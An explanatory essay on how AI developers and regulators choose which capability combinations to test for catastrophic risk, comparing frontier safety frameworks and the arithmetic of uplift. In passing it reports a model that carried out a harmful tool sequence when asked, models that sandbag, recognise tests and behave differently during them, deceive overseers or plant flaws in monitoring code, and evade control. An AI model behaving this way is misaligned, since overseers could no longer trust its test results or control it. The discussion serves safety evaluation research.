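# Choosing which combinations of AI capabilities to test for catastrophic risk, and what the choice misses

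## Why evaluators test a few combinations of capabilities and not all of them

Dangerous-capability evaluations test an AI model for abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as skill at breaking into computer systems or expert knowledge of pathogens. Developers run these tests on their most advanced models before release, and government institutes and independent evaluators run others. Toby Shevlane and colleagues at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research institutes made an early case for them in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023). The paper argues that current methods of building general-purpose AI tend to produce harmful abilities along with useful ones, and that developers cannot make responsible decisions about training, releasing or securing a model without knowing which harmful abilities it has.

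A general-purpose model has many abilities and far more ways to combine them, so evaluators can't test every combination. They choose a few areas to test in depth, based on their judgement of where a catastrophe could come from.

### What a capability combination is

A capability combination is a set of abilities that is hazardous when one model, or one user with a model, has them all, even if each is harmless alone. *When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives an everyday example involving "skills", small add-ons that members of the public write for AI coding assistants. A user might install one add-on that can read files but has no network access, and another that can send data over the internet but cannot open files. Neither can leak a private document alone, but the assistant can use both, so it can open the document with one and send it out with the other.

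Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, expresses the same idea mathematically. An AI that can read files (*u*₁) and send data (*u*₂) can leak a document (*f*), but neither ability is enough on its own. An ordinary diagram of abilities can't show this, because an arrow from one ability to another means that the first is enough to bring about the second. Spera instead uses rules that can have several preconditions and apply only when all of them are present, such as {*u*₁, *u*₂} → {*f*}. The closure of a set of abilities is the set that results from applying all the rules until they add nothing new. The sets {*u*₁} and {*u*₂} are each their own closure, but the closure of {*u*₁, *u*₂} is {*u*₁, *u*₂, *f*}, so two sets that are safe separately have an unsafe union.

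Spera does not present this as a surprise, since computer-security researchers have studied such cases for decades. In practice, certifying each part does not certify the whole. Rules with several preconditions are also common, appearing in 42.6% of 900 recorded runs from public benchmarks in which AI systems used several tools. That figure measures how often abilities depend on one another jointly, and most such dependencies are harmless, such as needing both a flight price and a visa check before booking a ticket.

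Whether an AI model completes a hazardous combination of capabilities can depend on what the user already has. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer by Carter Musheno of the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the path to a harmful outcome as a ladder. A state, a criminal group or a trained scientist starts with some rungs in place, such as money, materials, staff or expertise, and a model may supply some of the missing ones. For example, a model that writes good propaganda gives little help to someone without an audience but much more to someone who has one.

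### Why nobody can test them all

The number of sets of *k* abilities in a list of *n* is *n*! / (*k*!(*n* − *k*)!). If there were 100 abilities and each test took one hour, testing every pair would take 4,950 hours, or about 2.4 years of 40-hour weeks (2,080 hours a year). Testing every set of three would take 161,700 hours, or about 78 years.

| Abilities in each set | Number of sets | Working years at one hour a test |
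|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,950 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 161,700 | 78 |
| 4 | 3,921,225 | 1,885 |

A small team could work through all the pairs of capabilities. One person would need about 78 years to work through all the sets of three, and nearly 2,000 years for all the sets of four. Counting sets of every size, there are about 10³⁰.

A trustworthy test would also probably take longer than an hour. Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute give an example in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024). GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, at first exploited only 5% of one class of software flaw in a security benchmark. Other researchers then gave it better scaffolding, the software that supplies a model with tools and organises its attempts, and its score rose to 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. One quick trial of each combination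 would miss a good deal of what a model can do, and evaluators would have to repeat all the tests for every new model.

A developer could run the tests in parallel. A thousand computers would finish the 161,700 one-hour tests in under a week, but testing every set of five capabilities would take them more than eight years. People would also have to decide beforehand what counts as a dangerous result, and then judge the results.

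Wang and colleagues met both difficulties in a setting where checking a combination is about as easy as it can be. They took 651 add-ons that had each passed inspection alone and had a program examine all 211,575 possible pairs. Triples would have numbered 45.8 million. To make the check feasible, they reduced every add-on to a profile of eight basic capabilities, such as reading files or starting other programs, and wrote down ten forbidden patterns of those capabilities in advance. The program flagged 22.25% of the pairs. A human reviewer then audited a sample of 200 flagged cases. After weighting the sample to match the whole, the researchers estimated that only about 18% were real risks (95% confidence interval 11% to 27%). The program also could not flag pairs that were dangerous in ways that the ten patterns didn't cover.

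A model also won't necessarily use the abilities it has. Wang and colleagues directly asked several models to carry out a harmful sequence with a flagged combination. Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, began the sequence in all 39 trials, while Sonnet 4.6 refused. An exhaustive search for combinations would show what a model can do, but evaluators would still have to test what it does when asked.

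Testing each ability separately and dropping the weak ones before testing combinations would shorten the work without requiring evaluators to decide in advance which harms matter, but it could miss dangerous combinations. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of possible routes to civilisational catastrophe, argues that several moderate abilities may be effective together in a suitable workflow. Middling scores on each ability therefore do not guarantee that the combination is weak.

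In Spera's mathematical framework, adding abilities never makes an unsafe set safe, so an evaluator who finds a small unsafe set can skip every larger set that contains it, because those are unsafe too. If the rules for how abilities combine are known, a computer can also quickly work out a set's closure, meaning everything those abilities make possible together. For a general-purpose AI model, however, nobody has a list of these rules, and the tests would have to discover them. Spera leaves learning such rules from records of AI systems at work to future research.

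### Starting from the catastrophe

Evaluators usually work backwards from an outcome they want to prevent. They ask who could cause it and how, and then test only the combinations of capabilities that would make it easier.

Evaluators write this reasoning down as a threat model, an account of who could cause which harm, by what steps, and which AI capabilities would make it easier. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's plan for the safety of artificial general intelligence, has a similar definition for deliberate misuse: describing the most plausible pathways to harm, and the damage expected from each, to learn which capabilities are a useful sign of danger. *FUSE* (2026), a proposal for a common way of measuring dangerous capabilities, states that a "dangerous capability" can't be defined without a threat model. Skill in chemistry, for example, is a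 dangerous capability only in relation to someone who wants to use it to cause harm.

Threat models fall into risk domains, the broad areas of harm that a developer tracks, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. An evaluator's short list is the set of domains and combinations it picks to test in depth. Different organisations' lists overlap heavily. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear knowledge, psychological manipulation, AI research and development, and autonomy (the ability to act for long periods without human direction).

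Within a threat model, evaluators look for the bottleneck, the step that most often stops people who attempt the harm. They then ask how much uplift the AI model gives at that step, meaning how much better people do with the model than with the tools they already had. An AI system that only recites a textbook gives no uplift to someone who owns the textbook, even if the contents are dangerous.

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) breaks the resulting procedure into four steps. First, evaluators assess how a model could cause harm. Second, they design proxy tasks, which are safer or simpler stand-ins for the harmful activity. Third, they try hard to get the model to perform those tasks. Fourth, if the model succeeds, the developer takes some action fixed beforehand, such as withholding the model until the risk has been dealt with. If the model fails, the developer treats it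 as unlikely to have the dangerous ability.

Developers publish frontier safety frameworks that set out which severe risks they track and what they do when a model reaches a threshold. In the introduction to its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI says it believes that only "a limited number of AI capabilities" could pose new risks of severe harm. It tracks three areas most closely: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which is AI's ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI chose these areas using five criteria. One is a severity bar, the minimum harm a risk must threaten before the framework covers it, which OpenAI set at the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

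For each area OpenAI then set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which it requires stronger safeguards. A model reaches the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry if it can give people with only basic technical training meaningful uplift (help beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered) in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for models at the High threshold, and during development as well for models at the next threshold, "Critical". It applied the Critical level for the first time in September 2026, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had crossed that threshold in cybersecurity.

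Most entries on such lists look like single subjects, but the threat models behind them combine capabilities. OpenAI's category for biology and chemistry includes both access to expert knowledge and assistance with laboratory work. Its cybersecurity entry explicitly combines strong cyber skills with long-range autonomy. A model with both might get past OpenAI's own restrictions and monitoring, and the company could then lose its ability to track and reduce every other risk. Testing practice does not yet fully reflect these combinations. *FUSE* describes the existing evaluations as tied to particular companies, confined to one capability, or reported as separate measurements that nobody can merge into one profile.

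The sentence about a limited number of capabilities dates from April 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published another document to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union, and still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. By August, the company was rewriting the framework as its models approached or crossed thresholds, many of which dated from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

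### The concentration claim

Testing a short list of combinations saves labour however risk is distributed. It gives assurance only if nearly all catastrophic risk lies in a few combinations that people can name in advance. This is the concentration claim, and it has three premises.

1. Few combinations suffice for catastrophe. Harm above the severity bar requires someone to get past hard obstacles, such as scarce materials, rare skills or well-defended systems, and only a few sets of abilities would remove them.
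2. People can name these combinations in advance. Specialists in weapons, disease, computer security and AI know the obstacles well enough to work out, before a model has the abilities, which ones would matter.
3. Anything off the list is either less severe or shows itself through a listed capability. A plot that no evaluator has imagined might still depend on breaking into computers, in which case tests of cyber skill would give warning of it. A capability that evaluators monitor for this purpose is a tripwire.

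The assurance depends on all three premises together. If a few combinations suffice but nobody can identify them beforehand, evaluators cannot write the short list. The premise about tripwires concerns hazards that no threat model in use describes. If such a hazard could be just as severe without requiring any of the monitored abilities, clean test results would be evidence only about the listed hazards. Because the claim concerns nearly all of the risk, it is partly about proportions, which can be examined by calculation as well as by argument.

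OpenAI relies on this reasoning when it reserves its strictest safeguards for a few tracked areas. Google DeepMind relies on it when it argues that if a model fails dangerous-capability tests, misuse is implausible and no mitigation is necessary. Barnett and Thiergart doubt it because they think limited threat modelling will probably miss some risks, and that an AI system acting on its own may find routes to harm that no human evaluator has considered.

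## Choosing which risk domains to track

A short list gives assurance only about the risk domains on it, so much depends on how a developer picks them. OpenAI published its rule in the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework. Capabilities that meet five criteria become Tracked Categories, which OpenAI measures at every release the framework covers and for which it prepares safeguards in advance. The criteria apply to the risk that a capability creates:

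1. Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path by which frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, would enable a severe harm.
2. Measurable: evaluators can build or adopt tests of capabilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: at least one plausible threat model in the area leads to harm above the severity bar (thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage).
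4. Net new: without frontier AI, existing tools and resources (OpenAI gives those of 2021 as an example) could not produce the outcome at that scale, at that cost or in the hands of that threat actor.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

Some capabilities do not meet these criteria but could still cause or contribute to severe harm. OpenAI can make them Research Categories, which means it develops threat models and tests for them but has not yet set capability thresholds.

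### Four candidates

OpenAI explains its decisions without scoring each area on each criterion, so matching its reasons to the criteria takes some interpretation. Biology is the easiest area to match. The causal path is that, with a model's help, a person with basic training makes a known agent or an expert develops a new one. OpenAI has tests for the knowledge and tool use involved. It estimates that a new agent with high mortality and easy transmission could kill millions of people, and that society would have few safeguards against it, which covers severity and the lack of a remedy. Because the High threshold requires help beyond the tools of 2021, any model that reaches it offers something new.

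Chemistry shares the category with biology but gets less direct attention. OpenAI prioritizes biological tests because biological threats could do more damage, and it uses the results as indicators for the whole category. It might therefore be late to notice a model that became unusually good at chemistry alone.

Nuclear weapons are at least as severe a threat as anything on OpenAI's tracked list, but the company moved them to its research category in 2025. It explained that a weapon requires fissile material and specialised equipment that an AI model cannot supply, and that much of the necessary expertise is classified, so OpenAI cannot fully study the subject outside a classified setting. The physical barriers suggest that the risk from a model is low, because the model would not remove the bottleneck, whereas the classification suggests only that OpenAI is badly placed to assess the risk.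 The company still builds safeguards against requests for help with such weapons and tests whether its models refuse them.

OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as enough independence to carry one of its "High" threat models, such as a cyberattack, through to the end. It kept autonomy as a research category because it considered the threat model too immature for the scrutiny that tracked areas receive. Under this definition, autonomy is hazardous mainly in combination with something else. OpenAI plans for this by requiring a report on its safeguards against a misaligned model, one that causes the harm on its own initiative, if a model reaches the High or Critical threshold in any tracked area.

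Two other research categories, sandbagging and undermining safeguards, also matter because they can make clean test results in biology or cyber less trustworthy, even if they don't cause a catastrophe directly. A model that sandbags performs worse in tests than it would in real use. A model that undermines safeguards might deceive its overseers or plant flaws in the code that monitors it.

Persuasion is on neither list. OpenAI decided that the risks from persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, and argued that many of them need society-wide solutions. In the accompanying announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company assigned persuasion to other policies, which include restricting the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigating influence operations.

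### The list of December 2023

The first version of the framework (OpenAI, 2023) had a different list, which covered cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats.

| Tracked in December 2023 | Treatment from April 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Tracked |
| CBRN threats | Biology and chemistry tracked; nuclear and radiological threats in research |
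| Model autonomy | AI self-improvement tracked; long-range autonomy and autonomous replication in research |
| Persuasion | Outside the framework |

In 2023 OpenAI gave mostly practical reasons for how it grouped risks. Separate categories let it tune a model for one kind of misuse to test the worst case, hire specialists for each area, and apply safeguards to one area without disrupting the others. The company expected the categories to interact, and acknowledged grouping some risks for "operational efficiencies" and to keep the set compact. It also called the list a minimal set of tripwires and committed to looking for categories it had not yet thought of.

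The boundaries are therefore partly administrative, and a combination of capabilities can cross them. For example, OpenAI tested social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving up access or information, under persuasion in 2023, although an attacker would often use it to break into a computer system. When OpenAI dropped the persuasion category, it added social engineering to the definition of long-range autonomy and put deception in the category for undermining safeguards. Both are research categories without thresholds of their own.

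When OpenAI split up model autonomy, it made self-improvement a tracked category because it saw a distinct risk of a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities that people would find hard to follow. It considered this risk plausible, net new and potentially irremediable. It also had separate tests for self-improvement. Long-range autonomy and autonomous replication (a model's ability to survive, copy itself and acquire resources) did not have equally mature threat models.

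These moves changed OpenAI's commitments. Under the 2023 rules, it could release only models that scored "medium" or lower in every category once safeguards were in place. A model as persuasive as what OpenAI called a country-wide change agent would have scored "high", so OpenAI could not have released it without better safeguards. Since April 2025, that restriction has not applied to persuasive ability at any level.

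### What other developers and lawmakers cover

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the independent AI evaluator METR, listed twelve developers with such policies. Anthropic, Google and Meta have each chosen different risk domains to track from those OpenAI tracks.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. One of these covers help for people with basic technical training, and the other covers expertise that could replace the rare specialists needed to develop novel weapons. A third threshold concerns misaligned systems in high-stakes settings. The fourth covers automated research in fields where fast progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI.

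That policy sets no threshold for cyberattacks or persuasion. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and wants to keep the policy focused on the risks it prioritises most. It addresses its legal obligations in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. On its transparency page, Anthropic (2026) describes this framework as covering cyber offence, CBRN threats, sabotage and loss of control, and harmful manipulation. Anthropic's summary when it announced the framework in December 2025 listed all of these except manipulation.

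Anthropic also wants governments to require some tests that its voluntary policy does not tie to a threshold. In June 2026, it recommended that the law require frontier developers to test for a defined set of catastrophic risks, including offensive cyber operations (Anthropic, 2026).

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses a single list of risk domains, which covers CBRN threats, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and a joint domain for automated AI research and misalignment. Google identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm in each domain and sets its Critical Capability Levels at the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to follow those paths. In April 2026 it added lower Tracked Capability Levels for CBRN and for AI research and misalignment, to catch significant but less than severe risks. If a model reaches none of these levels, Google treats its risk as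 acceptable for further development and release. Google could therefore treat a model's risk as acceptable even if the model had a dangerous ability outside these domains.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers chemical and biological threats, cybersecurity, and loss of control, which Meta added in this version. Meta starts with catastrophic outcomes, describes scenarios that could produce them, and then identifies the capabilities that would enable each scenario. It has also identified other potentially catastrophic outcomes, but will not designate them as catastrophic under the framework until researchers can measure them rigorously.

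The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, names four risks: CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Developers that sign it must also look for other systemic risks from their models, including large-scale harm to public health, public security, fundamental rights or society. The list is therefore not fixed, but each developer decides which risks to add.

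California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft. The cyber provision thus combines attack skill with autonomy, so an attack in which a person closely directed the model would fall outside it.

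| Document | Biology and chemistry | Nuclear and radiological | Cyberattacks | AI research and loss of control | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Tracked | Research | Tracked | Self-improvement tracked, autonomy in research | No |
| OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) | Yes | Yes, threat models unfinished | Yes | Yes, partly exploratory | Yes, exploratory |
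| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (July 2026) | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Anthropic, compliance framework (as described in July 2026) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google, Frontier Safety Framework (April 2026) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta, Advanced AI Scaling Framework | Yes | No | Yes | Loss of control | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Loss of control | Yes |
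| California's law | Yes | Yes | Only without meaningful human oversight | Evading control | No |

Every document covers biology, chemistry and some form of losing control of AI, and all but one cover cyberattacks. This agreement is some evidence that specialists can name the important domains in advance, but it would be stronger evidence if the eight documents had been developed independently. OpenAI based its five criteria partly on an earlier Meta framework, Google refers readers to the policies of Anthropic and OpenAI, and several of the documents exist to satisfy the same laws. A hazard that one group overlooked could therefore easily be missing from all of them.

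The severity bar explains only part of the variation in which domains are tracked. California's law sets its bar at 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, far below the bar in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A lower bar should admit more kinds of harm, but the law leaves out manipulation, which Google includes in a framework for severe risks.

### The dispute over persuasion

In December 2023, OpenAI described the top level of its persuasion category as the power to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest, and called this a potential weapon for controlling nation-states. By April 2025, it no longer thought the category met its definition of severe harm.

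Part of the explanation may be that the 2025 bar measures harm in deaths, grave injuries and dollars. A stolen election could be a disaster for a country without causing a measurable number of any of these, unless the threat model extends to a war or an economic collapse, and each added step makes the causal path harder to establish. Persuasion also fits poorly with the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable, because public opinion usually shifts slowly and opponents can respond. This reasoning follows from OpenAI's criteria, though OpenAI did not spell it out.

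Five months later, by contrast, Google added a category for models whose manipulative abilities people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations. The category appeared in the September 2025 version of its framework, the third since Google DeepMind began the series in May 2024. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), the source of that definition, also reported that the company had developed new evaluations involving human participants. In the same update, Google DeepMind (2025) sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that warrant the strictest safeguards.

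In May 2026 OpenAI returned manipulation to its published commitments, this time in the Frontier Governance Framework, its document for legal compliance, which also covers cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control. OpenAI defined the risk as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, for example through influence operations or election interference.

OpenAI covers manipulation in much less detail than the other three risks. For cyber offence, CBRN threats and loss of control, it estimates the probability and severity of harm and sets out three tiers of capability. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and sets no such tiers, so although the legal requirement put manipulation on the list, OpenAI has not defined a level of capability at which it must act. It also argues that monitoring after release may deal with manipulation risks better than testing a model beforehand.

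OpenAI has a reasonable case for monitoring. The damage from an influence operation depends heavily on factors outside the model, such as an audience, a network of accounts and a tense political moment. An experiment can measure how far a conversation with a model shifts someone's beliefs, but if the main difficulty is reaching an audience, testing the model alone won't show that. A company that monitors its own service can see hundreds of accounts pushing the same message.

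Monitoring also has a gap, because it begins only after people have access to the model and works only where the developer can see them. Google's definition of misuse includes the use of stolen models, but a developer can't see what a thief does with a copy, or what people do with a model that anyone can download. In those cases, a test before release is the developer's last chance to change its mind. Testing and monitoring catch different things, and neither company's argument gives a strong reason to do without the other's method.

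### Do the criteria favour what is easy to test?

Andrew Maynard, who studies risk and emerging technology at Arizona State University, uses the term "orphan risks" for those that organisations tend to overlook because they are hard to quantify and fit poorly into ordinary risk management. His account suggests an objection to OpenAI's criteria. If a risk must be measurable before a company tracks it, a serious hazard can stay off the list because nobody has worked out how to test for it. The hazard then gets less of the staff and money that might produce a test, so it remains unmeasurable.

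The frameworks offer some evidence for this worry. Meta leaves potentially catastrophic outcomes out of its framework until it can measure them. Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers several fields, but for now Anthropic tests only AI research under it, partly because this is "more tractable to assess" than the others. Anthropic also has better reasons for this focus, since AI systems are probably strongest in that field at present and faster AI research could bring on every other threat sooner. Even so, if a model transformed weapons research first, it would do so in a field that Anthropic's policy names but its evaluations for this threshold do not yet examine.

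The "net new" criterion is open to a similar complaint, since AI could make an old harm much worse without creating a new one. OpenAI's wording addresses most of this complaint by counting an outcome as new if existing tools could not achieve it at the same scale, at the same cost, or for the same users. A familiar fraud could therefore qualify if AI made it vastly cheaper. Persuasion might well qualify too, because OpenAI argued in 2023 that models could make persuasive material at almost no cost.

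Slow harms are less likely to meet the requirement that damage be instantaneous or irremediable. A gradual loss of trust in public information might eventually do great damage, but people would not feel it at once, and for years someone could plausibly claim that it could be remedied. Orphan risks of this kind could fail to meet the requirement even if researchers learned to measure them well.

The main reply to the objection is that a framework has to specify when a company should act. OpenAI's thresholds do this by tying safeguards to test results, which is impossible for a risk that nobody can measure. Executives could declare such a risk present or absent as it suited them, and outsiders would have no test result to hold them to. Requiring precautions against every conceivable harm would also spread a limited staff across problems of very unequal importance, which OpenAI's high severity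 bar is meant to prevent.

This is a good argument for keeping unmeasured risks out of the list of numerical thresholds, but companies can still act on those risks, and the developers' policies include ways to do so without a precise test. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems depends partly on how heavily people rely on a system and how much access it has to sensitive assets, which a company can determine from its own operations. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. The company's response to long-range autonomy uses a trigger from the tracked categories, so it needs no separate score for autonomy.

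OpenAI's research categories could in principle keep a risk from being neglected, since they make someone responsible for developing the missing threat model and tests. The framework provides for periodic reviews and, where feasible, published summaries. But it sets no deadline for either giving a category a threshold or removing it from the list, so a risk could stay in a research category while models became capable enough to pose it.

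Whether a risk is measurable can also depend on who is measuring it. OpenAI cannot fully study nuclear weapons development because the information is classified, but a government laboratory with the right clearances could. OpenAI plans to consult American national security officials on how to assess the risk. If those officials can run the tests, nuclear threats fail OpenAI's measurability criterion, and so stay off its tracked list, more because a private company's access is limited than because the risk is hard to measure.

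## Turning a feared outcome into capabilities that can be tested

A risk domain such as cyberattacks is too broad to test directly, so evaluators have to narrow it to particular abilities and decide how much of each would be dangerous. They do this through threat modelling, which AI developers adapted from cybersecurity and national security. Threat modelling starts with broad kinds of catastrophe and moves to specific outcomes, according to the *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers.

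### From outcome to capability

Meta has published one of the fuller examples of this procedure. Its entry on fraud shows the order of the work:

1. Outcome: fraud, extortion and scams on a large scale cause mass casualties or significant financial loss.
2. Actor: evaluators decide who might attempt this and what they already have. For fraud, this includes scam centres that rely on human staff.
3. Steps: the scammers choose victims, win their trust, avoid detection and move the money.
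4. Bottlenecks: Meta and outside experts study current scams to find what limits them most. One limit is the manual work of handling payments.
5. Capabilities: an AI system could relieve these limits if it could run tens of thousands of realistic accounts, or manage chains of payments, with little human help.
6. Threshold: for each capability, Meta sets the performance at which it would rate the risk as high.
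7. Test: Meta evaluates the capability in the form in which it plans to release the model.

Meta applies the same chain to its other risk domains:

| Outcome | Threat scenario | Examples of enabling capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| A cyberattack causes mass casualties or significant financial loss | Attackers break into an organisation with typical security for much less time or money than before | Running a long intrusion independently, writing personalised phishing messages at scale, evading detection, mapping complex networks |
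| Known medium-impact biological or chemical weapons spread to people with low or moderate skill | Small groups gain enough scientific ability to complete complex work | Graduate-level science, PhD-level knowledge of the relevant specialty, explaining technical material to non-experts |
| The developer can no longer evaluate a model's safety before deployment | The model's behaviour in tests consistently fails to predict its behaviour in use | Recognising a test, changing behaviour during it |

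Each row describes a combination of capabilities. The last row is the simplest, because a model misleads its testers only if it can tell when it is being tested and behaves differently during tests.

In its first framework, Meta (2025) defined enabling capabilities as those essential to a threat scenario, and its initial tests checked whether a model had all of them. If a scenario needs every capability on the list, evaluators can clear a model by showing that it lacks one. Meta also wrote each scenario to cover an essential part of the path to the outcome, reasoning that a model that could not enable that part could not bring about the catastrophe. This reasoning saves a lot of testing, but it fails if attackers can get around the supposedly essential part.

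Meta's first framework reserved its strictest response for a model that would "uniquely enable" a scenario, meaning that the scenario would not occur without that model. Read literally, this definition could exclude both of two equally capable models, because an attacker denied one could use the other. Meta now rates a model's risk as high if deploying it could substantially contribute to a scenario, and its scenarios are meant to cover the whole path to the feared outcome. The first public list of scenarios had a separate entry for people with low or moderate skill reliably carrying out complex laboratory protocols. The current list has no such entry, although its broader scenario about complex chemical and biological work could include it.

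Finding the bottleneck requires some estimate of how hard each step is. Rodriguez and colleagues use cost. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), experts count any step that takes at least 10% of an attack's total resources as a bottleneck, and the researchers then measure how much AI reduces its cost. Murray and colleagues, at the nonprofit SaferAI, prefer to estimate each step's chance of success, because they think this applies to more kinds of risk.

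The researchers first estimate the chances without AI, using past incidents and expert review. To check that the review worked, they gave one cybersecurity expert twelve estimates, including three they had deliberately falsified, and he objected to all three. They then ask experts how the chances would change if an attacker had a model that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty. A single risk model can take specialists up to a month of part-time work. In the companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), nine experts estimated uplift for one scenario, and the researchers tried using language models in place of experts to produce estimates at scale.

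Some thresholds specify an ability, and others specify how much a model helps someone carry out a threat scenario. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), most published frameworks base their biological thresholds on whether a model would significantly help people with limited scientific expertise obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat.

### Three kinds of assessment

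The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* sorts the tests developers use into three kinds, which differ in cost and in what a reassuring result can show.

A relative capability assessment compares a new model with one the developer has already evaluated. If the new model scores consistently lower than a model judged safe without safeguards, the developer can infer that it is safe too. If the two are similar and the old model needed safeguards, the new one needs the same ones. These comparisons take few resources because they mostly use automated benchmarks, but any mistake in the earlier judgement carries over. They can also miss a new kind of ability. For example, the Forum says a model that can process new kinds of input useful in a laboratory might deserve a full assessment even if its general scores are unremarkable.

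A bottleneck assessment tests whether a model can get someone past a step that experts consider a barrier. If it can't, the developer can argue that the barrier would remain even if everyone had the model. This argument depends on the experts having chosen the right step. For example, if they treat coming up with ideas for new biological threats as the bottleneck, a model that fails at this might still help in ways nobody tested. Testing models one at a time can also miss the risk from combining them. An attacker could use one model good at generating ideas and another good at carrying them out, even if neither would be enough alone. Meta says it may examine such combinations.

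A threat simulation assessment has people or models attempt a large part of the path to harm under safe conditions. In biology, novices might work through a harmless version of the steps, some with access to the model and some without. Researchers then compare the success rates, so they do not have to decide in advance which step matters most. This type of assessment provides the most direct evidence of the three, but it is also the most expensive. The Forum suggests that developers might run such studies periodically to assess the general state of AI, rather than for every model. The simulations are easier than real attacks in some respects, because organisers provide the laboratory, the materials and a clear goal.

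Any measure of uplift also needs a reliable baseline. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) said that variable biological data and tacit laboratory knowledge, which people learn by practice, make it hard to set a credible baseline. In cybersecurity, records of attacks made without AI will become scarcer as AI becomes part of ordinary work. Researchers may then have to recruit people to work without it.

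A developer can use these assessments in sequence, moving to one that takes more work when a simpler one no longer rules out danger. Meta's cyber tests follow a similar pattern, starting with simple hacking challenges that involve one target and few defences. If the model scores below 75% in every category when given ten attempts per challenge, Meta concludes that its risk is "moderate or lower". If the attempts were independent and the challenges equally hard, 75% over ten attempts would correspond to a success rate of only about 13% per attempt, so the screen is fairly sensitive.

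If the model reaches 75% in any category of the simple tests, Meta provisionally rates its risk as high and withholds that deployment while it runs harder tests. These include breaking into a defended network of several machines and automating a step that threat modelling has identified as a bottleneck. A model that scored 70% in every category would not face the harder tests, even though a real attack might need several of those skills together. This gap may matter little in practice, because the simple tests leave out most of the defences that a real attacker would face.

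### Why testing one capability at a time can mislead

In an example with invented numbers, causing a harm requires five steps, all of which must succeed. The overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step, *P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅. Steps 3 and 5 are hard, and an AI model might raise the chance of success at either or both to 0.8.

| AI help | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Overall chance |
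|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.0% |
| Step 3 only | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 4.1% |
| Step 5 only | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 8.2% |
| Steps 3 and 5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 32.8% |

Help with step 3 alone raises the overall chance of success by about 3 percentage points, and help with step 5 alone raises it by about 7. An evaluator who measured these effects separately and added them to the baseline would expect a model with both abilities to raise the chance to about 11%. It actually rises to 33%, because the effects multiply. Help with step 3 makes success four times as likely and help with step 5 makes it eight times as likely, so together they make it 32 times as likely.

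Suppose a developer requires stronger safeguards when the overall chance reaches 10%. A model with only one of the abilities would fall below the threshold, but a model with both would be far above it. Murray and colleagues say one reason to build risk models is that a capability below the level of concern by itself may exceed it when combined with another.

The example also shows that a small threat simulation could reveal the danger of the combination while missing the effect of help with step 3 alone. Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of finding a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would need roughly 400 people in each group to distinguish an overall success rate of 4% (help with step 3 alone) from one of 1%, but only a few dozen in each to distinguish 33% (the combination) from 1%.

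### Where the arithmetic fails

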